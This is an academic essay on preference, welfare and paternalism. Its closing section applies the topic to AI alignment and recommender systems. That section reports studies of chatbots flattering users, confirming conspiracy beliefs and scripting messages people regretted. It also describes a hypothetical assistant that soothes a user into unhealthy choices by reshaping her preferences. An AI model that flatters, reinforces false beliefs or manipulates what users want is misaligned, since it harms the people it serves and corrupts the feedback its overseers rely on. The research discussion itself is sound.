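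On this reading, Joe's basic desires have constitutive authority over his good, but they may leave it partly unsettled. His choices are uncertain evidence of those desires, since someone with quite definite desires may choose differently when she is tired. Thoma also worries that her own proposal allows officials to correct people's choice of means. Many liberals defer to people even when those people are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, and she asks why liberals should not also defer to people who are wrong about how to get what they want. One answer is that people usually welcome such corrections, as the pedestrian in London presumably would. But predicting that people will welcome correction does not give anyone permission to keep correcting a person who objects.

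### Clear mistakes

Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, is more willing to intervene. He recommends a working presumption that each person is the best judge of what will promote her own well-being, to the extent that she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. In his examples, Jerry would like to lose weight but doesn't know how many calories are in the restaurant lunches he orders, and Pamela is entitled to a tax credit and has long been planning to apply for it next month. Calorie labels might help Jerry, and a reminder might help Pamela, without anyone questioning what they want. Sunstein calls this "means paternalism" and compares it to a GPS device, which helps drivers reach destinations they have chosen.

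His presumption resembles Bernheim's deference to well-informed judgments, but Sunstein doubts that the distinction between direct and indirect judgments is much use. Norma wants the box because she wants the apples. But she may want the apples for a good snack, the snack for a good afternoon, and the afternoon as part of a good life. If only her desire for a good life counts as direct, officials could respect it while overruling almost everything she does. If her preference for apples also counts as direct, she may still be wrong about how much she will enjoy them. Bernheim answers that someone who knows from experience what apples and pears are like will choose correctly between them. This is convincing for fruit, but people deciding whether to marry or move to California have much less experience to rely on.

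Sunstein would also let regulators set the presumption aside for the sake of a person's welfare, even if she is well informed. People sometimes die early or become seriously ill for things that were not worth it on any plausible account of welfare. Bernheim regards objections to a person's direct judgments as mere differences of opinion about what makes a life good. Sunstein thinks some direct judgments are mistaken on any reasonable view, though he urges great caution because reasonable people weigh goods differently. He therefore gives people evidential authority over their own good, and others can sometimes have better evidence about it.

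Sunstein's approach is most persuasive when almost everyone can recognise the mistake, as in the case of the pedestrian, and less so when it depends on calling something a bias. In another of his examples, Susan decides against the hybrid version of a car, which would have saved her a lot of money, because she gives too much weight to the present. Sunstein says she made a mistake unless she had some other reason, such as a shortage of cash. Bernheim is wary of such verdicts, and wonders whether economists who always favour people's long-run plans are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them. On his definition, Susan made a mistake only if she misunderstood her options, for example by underestimating what the hybrid would save her. If she understood them and still cared more about having the money now, a regulator has to decide whether that is a bias or simply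 what she wants.

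## Does rationality require a person to pursue her own welfare?

When Sunstein says Susan made a mistake about the hybrid, he assumes that she was trying to do well for herself. If she had bought the cheaper car so she could lend money to her brother, nobody would accuse her of giving too much weight to the present. Economists have often assumed that a rational person always tries to do well for herself, and a short argument seems to prove them right.

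Sumner (1993), in *Welfare, Preference, and Rationality*, builds the argument from two views that empiricist philosophers have tended to hold. After hedonism lost favour, a preference theory seemed to be the only plausible way to explain a person's welfare in terms of her own attitudes. The same philosophers were usually instrumentalists, who think that a person's reasons for action can come only from her own motivations. Together these views give two premises and a conclusion:

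- The welfare premise: a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her preferences.
- The rationality premise: rationality requires her to maximise the satisfaction of her preferences.
- The conclusion: rationality requires her to maximise her own welfare.

Suppose an agent has only a ranking. The welfare premise implies that the available option she ranks highest is best for her, and the rationality premise implies that she must choose it. So she must choose the option that is best for her. The argument depends on the words "consists in". If preferences were only good evidence of welfare, as Hausman holds, the option she ranked highest might sometimes be worse for her than another, and the conclusion would not follow.

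The conclusion concerns what she must do and leaves her motives open, so she could meet the requirement while thinking only of her children. But she could never rationally do what she knew to be worse for herself, and Sumner thinks "something has clearly gone wrong". Instrumentalists don't usually believe reason gives everyone the same goal. David Hume, whom many of them follow, denied that it was contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". The two premises together imply egoism, even though each seems to leave people free to care about anything they like.

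### A parent's choice

Suppose Ruth is an architect whose young son is seriously ill. She can give up her career to look after him, or keep working and pay a nurse, who would do it adequately but less well. She knows how each life would go. At home, she would miss her work for years. If she kept working, she would feel guilty for a while but would get over it and enjoy her career. She ranks staying at home first, and she stays at home.

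According to the welfare premise, staying at home was better for Ruth because she ranked it first, so she is wrong if she says that she gave up a great deal for her son. Someone who finds this incredible might think that the career would have been better for her. But if he also accepts Sumner's conclusion, he has to say that Ruth was irrational, because she knowingly chose what was worse for herself.

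Most people would say that Ruth made a real sacrifice and that it was not irrational. If they are right, Sumner's conclusion is false, so either one of the premises is false or "preference" has different meanings in the two premises.

### Sen on self-interest and consistency

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) traces the self-interested agent of economic theory to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". Edgeworth did not think this was true of people in general, and described the typical man of his century as "an impure egoist". He thought it was accurate enough about war and trade, where people were unlikely to act for the general happiness. But Sen points out that people who do not act for the general happiness may still act for their families, friends, neighbours or social class.

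Later economists assumed self-interest for a different reason. They wanted to know whether an economy of selfish people, guided only by prices, could work in an orderly way. This is a sensible question even if nobody is entirely selfish. But answering it doesn't show that people are selfish, or that they would be irrational if they weren't.

Economists can also make self-interest true by definition, by treating the utility numbers that represent a person's revealed preferences as a measure of her interests. She can then hardly fail to pursue her own interest unless she is inconsistent, for example by choosing x over y and then immediately y over x. Sen calls this "definitional egoism", and an extreme altruist would satisfy it as easily as a miser. The clergyman and philosopher Joseph Butler had already argued against this way of thinking in sermons published in 1726.

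These definitions describe rationality as consistency, which is different from welfare-based rationality. Consistency is still a real requirement, because economists can derive predictions about demand from it that observations could in principle refute. People's love of variety and changing tastes make those predictions hard to test, however. Consistency also gives a person little help in deciding what to prefer.

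The philosopher Warren Quinn's case of the self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as a challenge to transitivity, shows how little rationality requires a person to pursue her own welfare. A woman has a device in her body with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week she can turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. Each step adds a negligible amount of pain, so each week she prefers to take the money. Eventually she is in such pain that she would gladly give up her fortune to return to 0.

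Her preferences go round in a circle, so they are inconsistent. She could make them consistent by deciding in advance to stop at some mild setting, or by coming to prefer agony with a fortune to comfort without one. Someone who cares only about consistency has no reason to recommend one change over the other, but someone who thinks rationality concerns her welfare can say the second would be a disaster.

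### Sympathy and commitment

A defender of self-interest might say that Ruth's choice was good for her because she loves her son. Sen distinguishes two ways concern for others can affect what someone does. You act from sympathy if learning that a stranger is being tortured makes you feel ill, and you help him partly to feel better. You act from commitment if the knowledge doesn't make you any worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are prepared to do something about it.

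Sen considers acting from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because the person shares in the other's pleasure or pain. This seems too harsh as a description of her motives. Ruth may feel better whenever her son feels better, even if she does not help him in order to relieve her own distress. But Sen is right that a person who acts from sympathy may still be choosing what is good for her. If her son's suffering would have made Ruth miserable at work for the rest of her life, staying at home could have been better for her as well as for him.

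A committed person may choose what she expects to be worse for herself. Sen also allows that a choice can show commitment when it happens to be best for her, as long as she would have made it even if it were not. Suppose Ruth unexpectedly enjoys the years at home. Her choice was still committed if she would have stayed anyway. We can't tell from her ranking which kind of concern moved her, because a mother who stayed at home purely to escape her own misery could have the same ranking.

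In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) argues that a person can have good reason to pursue aims other than her own interests, however broadly we define those interests. He credits the economist Gary Becker and others with broadening the idea of self-interest, which could help to save its link with rationality, but objects that they still treat rationality as the pursuit of self-interest alone. A person can also follow rules that go beyond pursuing her own goals. For example, Ruth and her husband might have agreed to take turns at home. When her turn comes, she may keep to the agreement simply because it is her turn, even if breaking it would not harm any of her goals.

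### Present aims and lifelong interests

Parfit distinguishes two theories that Sumner conflates. On the self-interest theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would be best for her over her whole life, and it is irrational for her to do what she believes will be worse for her. On the present-aim theory, what she has most reason to do depends on what she wants or values when she acts. The simplest version uses her actual desires, and another uses the desires she would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly. Parfit prefers a critical version, on which some desires are irrational even under those conditions, and others may be rationally required.

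Sumner's rationality premise resembles the simplest present-aim theory, and his conclusion resembles the self-interest theory. These theories can conflict even if welfare depends entirely on getting what one wants, because people's desires change. The welfare premise therefore doesn't make them equivalent, though it appears to. Suppose that at thirty-five Ruth most wants to be with her son, while at fifty she will most want to have continued her career. Her ranking at thirty-five cannot determine what is best for her if her later desires also count towards her welfare.

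Against the self-interest theory, Parfit imagines choosing a painful death to save several other people. He knows that if he didn't save them, his life would be well worth living and he would not be haunted by remorse. A self-interest theorist has to call his choice irrational. Parfit replies that the theorist must then show that concern for one's own good is more rational than any other concern. He thinks that a desire to help others, when this is admirable or a duty, is no less rational, and neither is an artist's desire to produce a masterpiece. He admits that he can't prove this, but it is a strong challenge, because it means that anyone who calls Ruth irrational has to find something wrong with her devotion to her son beyond the fact that it was bad for her.

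Parfit's other argument compares "me" with "now". An egoist may ask why she should give up her own happiness for someone else's greater happiness. A present-aim theorist can likewise ask why she should give up what she cares about now for something she will care about later. The egoist allows people to give special importance to themselves but not to the present, and Parfit thinks she cannot defend this combination. The egoist can reply that her later pains will still be hers, whereas a stranger's will not. That is a good reason for her to care about her future, but it does not show that her own future is all she should care about.

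The present-aim theory does not require anyone to care only about the present moment. Suppose a person's pain will stop for good if she endures it for one more minute. If she presses a button, it will stop at once but return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. Someone who cared only about how she felt at that moment would press the button, which Parfit considers absurd. On the present-aim theory, a person who now wants to avoid future pain has good reason not to press it. Parfit also suggests adding to the critical version of the theory that everyone ought to care equally about all parts of her own life, though this need not be her main concern.

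Even the self-interest theory does not imply that people should always be disposed to do what is best for themselves. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who wants above all to write the best books she can. Her devotion makes the work rewarding, but it also leads her to overwork until she is exhausted and, for a time, depressed. She would stop overworking only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her, which would be worse for her. If hedonism is true, it is better for Kate to have a desire that sometimes leads her to act against her own interests. A self-interest theorist can consistently advise her to keep the desire, even though he thinks each bout of overwork is irrational.

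### Prudential reasons

A person has a prudential reason to do something if it would be good for her. Ruth had a prudential reason to keep working, and she still had it when her son needed her. If she had given up her career for no reason, we could criticise her for it. Prudential reasons also explain why Susan's choice of car looks like a mistake when nobody else's interests are involved. A welfare-based theory of rationality makes the much stronger claim that prudential reasons always outweigh other reasons, which does not follow from any of this.

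Dorsey has questioned whether even prudence requires a person to maximise her good, and has defended giving some extra weight to the nearer future. If he is right, the self-interest theory is too demanding even about choices that affect only the person who makes them. Suppose Ruth has no child and turns down a slightly better job because she is content with the one she has. She had some reason to take the new job, but it seems too strong to call staying irrational. A self-interest theorist might answer that her contentment and the trouble of moving make staying just as good for her. That may be true in many cases, but the theorist cannot assume it in all of them without making her good depend on what she chooses.

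### Where the argument fails

Sumner later rejected the welfare premise. His 1996 book identifies welfare with authentic happiness, and Sobel (2010), in *Sumner on Welfare*, says that one of the book's main aims is to show that both hedonism and preference theories are inadequate. On Sumner's later view, Ruth may have been perfectly rational and still have made her life worse, depending on how happy she was and how happy she would have been otherwise. *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare*, from 2010, argues that his arguments support a slightly different theory. But any theory that separates Ruth's welfare from her ranking blocks the argument, including Sumner's theory, hedonism and objective list theories.

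Parfit rejects the rationality premise because he thinks it can be irrational to satisfy some desires. Strict self-interest theorists also reject it, because they think a person's reasons come from her welfare and not from her preferences. They accept Sumner's conclusion but need a different argument for it. Sen's claim that people can rationally follow rules even when doing so hinders their goals also counts against the premise, unless "preference" covers everything that might lead a person to choose something.

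If we reject only the rationality premise, we still get the wrong answer about Ruth. Rationality would no longer require her to maximise her welfare, but the welfare premise would still imply that she had done so and had sacrificed nothing. Parfit's criticism of irrational desires does not apply to her, because her desire to care for her son is not irrational. To say that she made a sacrifice, we have to reject or reinterpret the welfare premise.

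Heathwood distinguishes two senses of "preference", being attracted to something and merely being disposed to choose it. Ruth's disposition to choose explains why she stayed at home, but if she was more attracted to the life with the career, that life may have been better for her. In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) instead compares lives by adding up the desires satisfied within each. Ruth prefers the life at home, but the life with the career may contain many more satisfied desires. Heathwood admits that this method is "in a way less subjectivistic", because it gives less weight to how the person herself ranks the lives.

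Either reinterpretation blocks the argument by giving "preference" different meanings in the two premises, so nothing follows from them about whether a person must maximise her welfare. The rationality premise is plausible if "preference" means a person's considered ranking of everything that matters to her. The welfare premise is more plausible if the word means what appeals to her, or what she will want in the life she is going to live. This ambiguity probably best explains why both premises seemed obvious. But an economist who accepts this explanation has to give up the claim that Ruth's ranking alone shows what is good for her.

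### What "pursue your welfare" adds to a ranking

Suppose "x is better for Ruth than y" just means that Ruth ranks x above y. Then an option is best for her exactly when she ranks no available option above it, so "do what is best for you" and "do what you rank highest" recommend the same thing in every possible case. If Ruth had ranked the career first, both would have recommended the career.

She could still fail to follow this advice, for instance through weakness of will. But talking about her welfare adds nothing to the advice, and it doesn't help her if she is undecided. If she asks which life would be better for her, the only answer is whichever one she comes to prefer. Parfit thinks that definitions of this kind make the self-interest theory trivial, because it no longer differs from a version of the present-aim theory.

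If welfare is defined independently of Ruth's preference ranking, the advice to pursue it can be useful. If it consists in enjoyment, for example, she can discover that the life she ranks first is worse for her, and the advice then gives her a reason to go back to work. But she needs a second ranking, of how good each life would be for her, and she can't derive it from the first. This second ranking may still depend on her attitudes. Heathwood would base it on what attracts her, and Sumner on her authentic happiness.

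Two rankings are enough if only her own welfare matters. They may not be enough if her son's good matters too. Suppose Ruth could also work half-time:

| | Ruth's good | Her son's good |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Full-time work | Staying at home |
| Middle | Half-time work | Half-time work |
| Worst | Staying at home | Full-time work |

An egoist can base his advice on the middle column alone. Someone who thinks Ruth should give some weight to both her own good and her son's needs to know more than how the options rank. Half-time work might be nearly as good for Ruth as a full career, and nearly as good for her son as having her at home. Or it might ruin her career and leave him badly cared for. The rankings are the same in both situations, but half-time work is a sensible compromise only in the first. Ruth can weigh these things herself and form an overall preference, but an adviser who knew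 only the two rankings could not do this for her.

Informed-preference theories may seem to offer a middle position, and Fumagalli defends them against many objections. Under such a theory, "pursue your welfare" is useful advice to the thirsty walker by the polluted river, because the advice can conflict with her present ranking without relying on an external standard of good.

The informed-preference theory does not help with Ruth, who already knew the facts when she decided. Her informed preference was to stay at home, so the theory implies that staying was best for her, which is Overvold's objection again. If we also define rationality as satisfying informed preferences, Sumner's argument still applies. And once a person knows everything relevant, telling her to pursue her welfare adds nothing to telling her to follow her ranking.

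Judgment-based theories do better here. Ruth believes that her career would have been better for her, although she prefers to stay at home. If her considered beliefs settle what is good for her, the advice "pursue your welfare" adds something to her preference ranking while still relying on her own view. The advice is less useful to someone who has not made up her mind, such as Norma, who is wondering whether to give up the piano. It also gives Ruth no reason to put her own good first. She can believe that the career would be better for her but that she ought to look after her son, and rationally act on the second belief.

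## Can a machine learn what is good for a person from what she chooses and approves?

Ruth stays at home with her son, although she believes her career would be better for her. Suppose an AI assistant has only a complete record of what she does. It might predict her next choice very well, but nobody could tell from the record whether staying at home is best for her, a sacrifice she makes willingly, or the result of a misunderstanding.

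Companies face this problem whenever they use people's behaviour to train systems meant to help those people. A video site records what people watch. A chatbot company collects people's ratings of answers, trains a program called a preference model to predict the ratings, and adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the usual thinking behind such methods "preferentist". On this view, people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, numbers can represent those preferences, and an AI system serves a person by satisfying them.

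### Goals and mistakes

Computer scientists call the task of working out someone's goals from her actions inverse reinforcement learning. A program looks for a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number according to how well it serves her goals. If she never made mistakes, the program could keep only the reward functions on which everything she did was the best thing to do. Since people do make mistakes, programmers often assume that they are "noisily rational", choosing better options more often than worse ones. In the most common version, the probability that a person chooses option c is

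P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c)),

where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β indicates how reliably she picks what she prefers. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always takes the best option.

Suppose Norma takes an apple rather than a pear three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so β times the utility gap between the two fruits must equal the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A programmer who sets β at 1 will conclude that the gap is 1.1. But Norma's ranking only places the apple above the pear, and the programmer gets a size for the gap by assuming something about how often people choose badly.

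The same choices also fit the opposite conclusion. If β is −1 and the pear has the higher utility by 1.1, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities. Norma would then like pears better but usually pick the fruit she likes less. This is implausible, but more observations of her fruit choices would not help rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by her reward function R and her "planner" p, which turns her goals into actions and includes her biases and lapses. An observer sees only her behaviour π = p(R), which is what she would do in each situation. Any behaviour π is compatible with any reward function R, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the person's goals are. More data on her behaviour would not help, since Armstrong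 and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows π perfectly.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the pair of p and R. Some of the simplest pairs turn out to be absurd:

| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
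| Nothing at all | She does what she does regardless of her goals |
| To do exactly what she does | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing what she does | She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Reversing both halves of a sensible description, as with Norma and the pears, also barely lengthens it. These results depend on the programming language, since someone could contrive one in which the sensible description was the shortest. In an ordinary language, the sensible description is probably long, because it has to specify exactly how people go wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

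An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about which goals people are likely to have or what counts as a mistake. Economists who try to recover the preferences of an inner rational agent need them too. People judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A chatbot trained on human writing has presumably picked up many of these, which would help it guess that Norma prefers apples. But it would be interpreting her behaviour using other people's ideas about what is worth wanting, so her choices alone would not settle what is good for her.

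Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss two other responses. Researchers can give a program a list of known biases, but the list may be incomplete. Or they can have the program learn a person's biases and preferences together, but then Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort, which would at least exclude the Norma who perversely picks apples. But they don't think better inference would be enough, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values that a utility function leaves out. They would have an assistant follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on, instead of maximising the satisfaction of anyone's preferences.

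*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops this criticism. If someone puts her career before her relationships, her preferences look the same whether she is ambitious or has given in to social pressure. Edelman and colleagues think that appealing to her informed preferences, or ignoring choices she makes under the influence of addiction, relies on standards from outside her preferences. They seem right about addiction. Their claim about information is weaker, since Sobel has argued that subjectivists have their own reason to want preferences to be accurate. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent why a person cares about something as well as what she chooses, but concede that such models are still mostly theoretical.

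### Time spent and benefit received

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, while she is hoping he will move it out of reach. Online platforms are like the host when they treat time spent on a site as a sign of how much people benefit from it.

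In their model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. She has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a reflective side, called system 2. Each item is worth v on average to her reflective side, and looking at it costs her W, the value of what she could be doing elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that her reflective side still wants more, so it wants 1/(1−q) items on average. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. But each item has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive side, which then moves on to the next one before her reflective side can stop it. This adds p/(1−p) items on average, and each of them costs her W. So, for a user who visits the site:

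- Expected length of a session = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)
- Expected utility = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If her expected utility would be negative, her reflective side keeps her away from the site altogether.

Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.9, and the company makes its content steadily harder to put down:

| Pull of "one more item" (p) | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
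| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

The company sees sessions double in length while the user's benefit disappears. If it increases the pull further, she quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only the pull varies, the level that maximises time on the site leaves the user with no benefit.

The company cannot detect this from session length. Suppose it leaves the pull at 0 and makes its content interesting for longer, raising q from 0.9 to 10/11. The average session again grows from 10 items to 11, but her utility rises to 11, whereas increasing the pull to 0.5 reduced it to 9. Her repeated visits are not much help either, because they show only that her expected utility isn't negative.

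Gripping content may also be better content, so a company should not necessarily remove everything moreish. Suppose the average value v of an item rises with the pull p, so that v = 2 + 0.4p. The user's utility is then highest when p is 0.5, at 11 compared with 10 when there is no pull. As p rises further, her sessions keep getting longer but she benefits less, until at a pull of about 0.93 she looks at nearly 24 items and gains nothing.

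The company in the model tries only to benefit its users, so greed does not explain these results. But the utility column depends on a normative assumption, which Kleinberg and colleagues state openly. They treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences and the impulsive side's as obstacles to them. Some people who sit down to watch one video and happily watch five may have been too strict with themselves beforehand. The model excludes this possibility by making the extra videos worthless, while Bernheim and Rangel declined to say whether a person's earlier or later choice is the better guide. The model therefore shows how far time on a site can mislead a company if the reflective side is right, but it gives the company no reason to think that it is right.

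*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) also separates what drives users' choices from what the recommendations do for them, which it calls "enrichment". Enrichment is whatever users genuinely want to optimise, which could be their stated preferences, their long-term benefit or something else they value. This definition does not assume that a user's good is what her reflective side prefers, but a company using the model still has to decide what to measure as enrichment.

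### Asking people what they want to see

An obvious alternative is to ask the person. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that a recommender system could hardly avoid asking if it is to respect second-order preferences, or preferences about what to prefer. Someone may click on every headline about what a faded celebrity looks like now, but wish she were less drawn to them and spent the time on important news. Someone else may click just as often without any such wish, and their records would be identical.

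Studies of social media have found that what people say they want differs a great deal from what keeps them engaged. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. The algorithm favoured emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced the angry content, but may also have shown them more tweets they already agreed with.

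The gap was even more striking among the young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), who arranged their own feeds. The researchers scored how closely each feed's order matched the one that would maximise engagement. On average, the participants' feeds matched it less closely than randomly ordered feeds did. For these users, then, ranking by engagement was a worse guide than chance to what they said they wanted. Their own feeds exposed them to opposing political views at a similar level, so the echo chamber that worried Milli and colleagues is not inevitable.

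The method of asking matters too. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants described what they wanted in an interview and others specified it through a structured manual procedure. Each group then compared the resulting feed with a baseline feed:

| Method | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
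| Structured manual | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Only the interviews produced a statistically significant advantage. Conversation may be better at bringing out definite wishes that people already have, or people may form some of their wishes while they talk. In either case, a company that uses a poor method may wrongly conclude that its users have no complaints about their current feed.

Even a well-conducted interview may not reveal what is good for someone. Like Bonnie, a user may want something for reasons other than her own good. She may ask for more foreign news because she thinks citizens ought to follow it, even though she expects to enjoy her evenings less. An interviewer could ask separately about her own good, but the participants in the experiment said only which feed they preferred. *Bonsai* (2025), which describes a system that builds feeds from goals people state in their own words,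 reviews some research that comes closer to measuring welfare. In several studies, people who deactivated their social media accounts reported that their well-being improved.

### Approval of flattery

People who ask a chatbot for advice often rate the answer straight away. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how flattering answers affect people. They first tested 11 models of the time, including GPT-4o, which endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that a user was in the wrong, the models still took the user's side in 51 per cent of cases.

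The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot considered themselves 25 per cent more in the right, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those whose chatbot did not flatter. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict. They were no smaller when participants believed that a human had written the reply.

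In a preprint with the same title that covers two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated flattering replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings will tend to make it more flattering.

This doesn't show that flattery made the participants worse off. An apology may matter mostly to the person who receives it, and a hedonist could say that a comforting reply did the user good if nothing unpleasant followed. The live experiment also deliberately used ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people the chatbot supported may have been in the right.

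A better reason to distrust the ratings is that participants may have approved of the flattering replies because they misunderstood what they were getting. People often ask for advice to learn how their situation looks from outside, and these replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view. In the imagined conflicts, participants also didn't know that other readers had already judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. On Bernheim's definition, their approval would be a mistake only if they would have rated the reply differently had they understood, which the experiments did not test. It seems likely that many would have, though someone who wanted only comfort might have kept her rating.

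A person's approval is much better evidence that an answer helped her when she can check the result. If she asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet and the totals then add up, her thumbs-up indicates that it solved her problem. But if she asks whether she has treated her sister badly, she needs advice because she is unsure of her own judgment, and she has to use that same judgment to rate the answer.

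### Regret and continued belief

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of them from Anthropic, looked for similar problems in everyday use. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude classify the conversations. In tests, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

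Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

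To find out whether users approved, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This is weaker evidence that users like being disempowered than it may appear, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Potential for disempowerment is also different from actual harm, since someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message for her may get exactly the words she wanted.

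The researchers also tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses in training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the replies that this model scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. So training on people's preferences need not make the problem worse, but this preference model would not have prevented it.

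In some conversations the harm seems to have actually occurred. In about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, people had come to believe in conspiracies and other fantasies that the chatbot had confirmed, and some ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. Most of them expressed continued belief and no regret.

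The ratings differed in the same way. Users gave more thumbs-up than average where they had visibly adopted false beliefs, and far fewer where they had acted against their values. But the researchers often identified actions against a user's values by her expressions of regret, which made low ratings almost inevitable, so the ratings are weak evidence that users can recognise this kind of harm.

Regret is usually better evidence than approval at the time, because the person has seen what happened next. Someone who regrets sending a scripted message has also learned something about herself that would have been hard to predict. But she may be regretting bad luck, since a sensible message can get a cruel reply. People can also regret things that were good for them, such as leaving a partner who treated them badly.

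A lack of regret is much harder to interpret. Someone who is sorry that she followed a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it so. The people who ended relationships because of imaginary conspiracies were probably among the worst off in the study, yet a company that measured harm by counting regrets would have classed most of them as satisfied. Other people can see that something has gone wrong for them without relying on a disputed theory of welfare, because the conspiracies don't exist. Any informed-preference theorist would agree that these people's present preferences are a poor guide to their good.

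### Preferences that the system itself changes

Those users' beliefs often grew more elaborate during a conversation, as they asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. The chatbot was helping to produce the attitudes that their ratings would later express. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines the general problem.

In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, soothing people's worries about their health raised satisfaction more than constantly encouraging them to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes Alice and helps her order fast food. In the end she is truly satisfied and approves of what it has done, although her earlier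 self would have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues write θₜ for a person's state of mind at time t, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for the way she would rate events in that state. If a system's actions can change θ, its designers have to decide which state's ratings to add up. For example, a man who does not want to see conspiracy theories would rate the first one he sees at −100, but seeing it would make him a believer, and he would rate each later one at +100.

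- Real-time ratings judge each event by his state of mind when it happens. Three conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time work roughly like this.
- Final ratings judge everything by his state of mind at the end. He would by then be a believer who approved even of the first theory, so it pays to convert him immediately. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the standard way of training chatbots on ratings that people give after reading the answers.
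- Initial ratings judge everything by his state of mind at the start, so the system leaves him alone. But if he had started as a believer, it would keep him one, and would draw him back in if he began to have doubts.

Initial ratings have another drawback, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate it once he becomes one. A system that followed his initial ratings would push him into poetry and keep him there however miserable he became.

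Making the system plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. It removes the incentive to persuade people gradually, but it also keeps the system from accounting for long-term harm. Clickbait, for instance, attracts attention at first but later makes people trust the site less. YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and conclude that each either encourages objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most careful rule allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state of mind the person could come to have. For the man who might become a believer, only doing nothing passes this test. It could also stop a tutor from teaching a bored pupil to love mathematics if the pupil would object beforehand.

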